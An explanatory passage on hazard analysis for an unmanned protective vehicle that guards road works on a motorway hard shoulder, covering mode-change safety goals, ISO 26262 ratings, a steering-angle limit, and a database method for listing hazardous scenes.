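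Four modes have 12 possible changes between them. If every change must pass through Safe Halt, only six are permitted. A direct change from Follow to Coupled would then be a fault, even if the vehicle needed to be in Coupled mode.

Three of the project's safety goals apply in every mode. The system must prevent unintended or forbidden mode changes, carry out intended and permitted ones, and display the actual mode. A failed change can be as dangerous as an unwanted one. If the vehicle stayed in Follow mode past a motorway exit, a driver leaving the motorway might cut into the 90 m gap.

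The team rated each goal under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards that need only normal quality control fall below A. The team gave correct display of the mode an A because a wrong display could lead to the vehicle entering the nearest traffic lane. Before the project began, some of the project's experts had underestimated how much work the control logic and human interface would need.

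At first, the goal of keeping the vehicle on the hard shoulder put strict requirements on the sensors, control software, steering and brakes. The team then added a separate limit on the steering angle, so that an error would carry the vehicle into traffic more slowly. At 10 km/h, a vehicle pointing 30 degrees away from its lane moves sideways at 1.4 m a second, but at 5 degrees it moves only 0.24 m a second, which gives other drivers more time to react. The D rating moved to the steering limit, and the rating for staying on the hard shoulder fell to B.

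The team assigned obstacle detection no safety level because they judged that people could generally avoid such a slow vehicle. That assumption is reasonable for an alert adult but less so for a worker facing the other way or an injured driver lying beside a car.

The team identified hazards through repeated expert meetings, and Stolte and colleagues warn that experts may miss some. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a more systematic method for the same vehicle. The method combined every mode, function and malfunction with every type of scene in a database.

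Each scene has a few simple features, such as the boundary on each side of the vehicle, the weather, and whether a person or an object is on the hard shoulder. If all the listed combinations are possible, there are 1,152 scenes. The four modes bring this to 4,608 combinations before the engineers add any malfunctions. The database then removes irrelevant cases, such as those involving a function the vehicle does not perform in the current mode, and experts assess the rest.

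The database also removes combinations of two failures, in line with ISO 26262. This keeps the list manageable, but it can hide faults that do no harm until something else goes wrong. For example, the mode display might freeze on "Safe Halt" while the vehicle is stationary. Nobody would notice until a second fault switched the vehicle to Follow mode and it set off towards a worker who trusted the display. Testing the display each time the vehicle starts would catch many such faults before a second one occurs.
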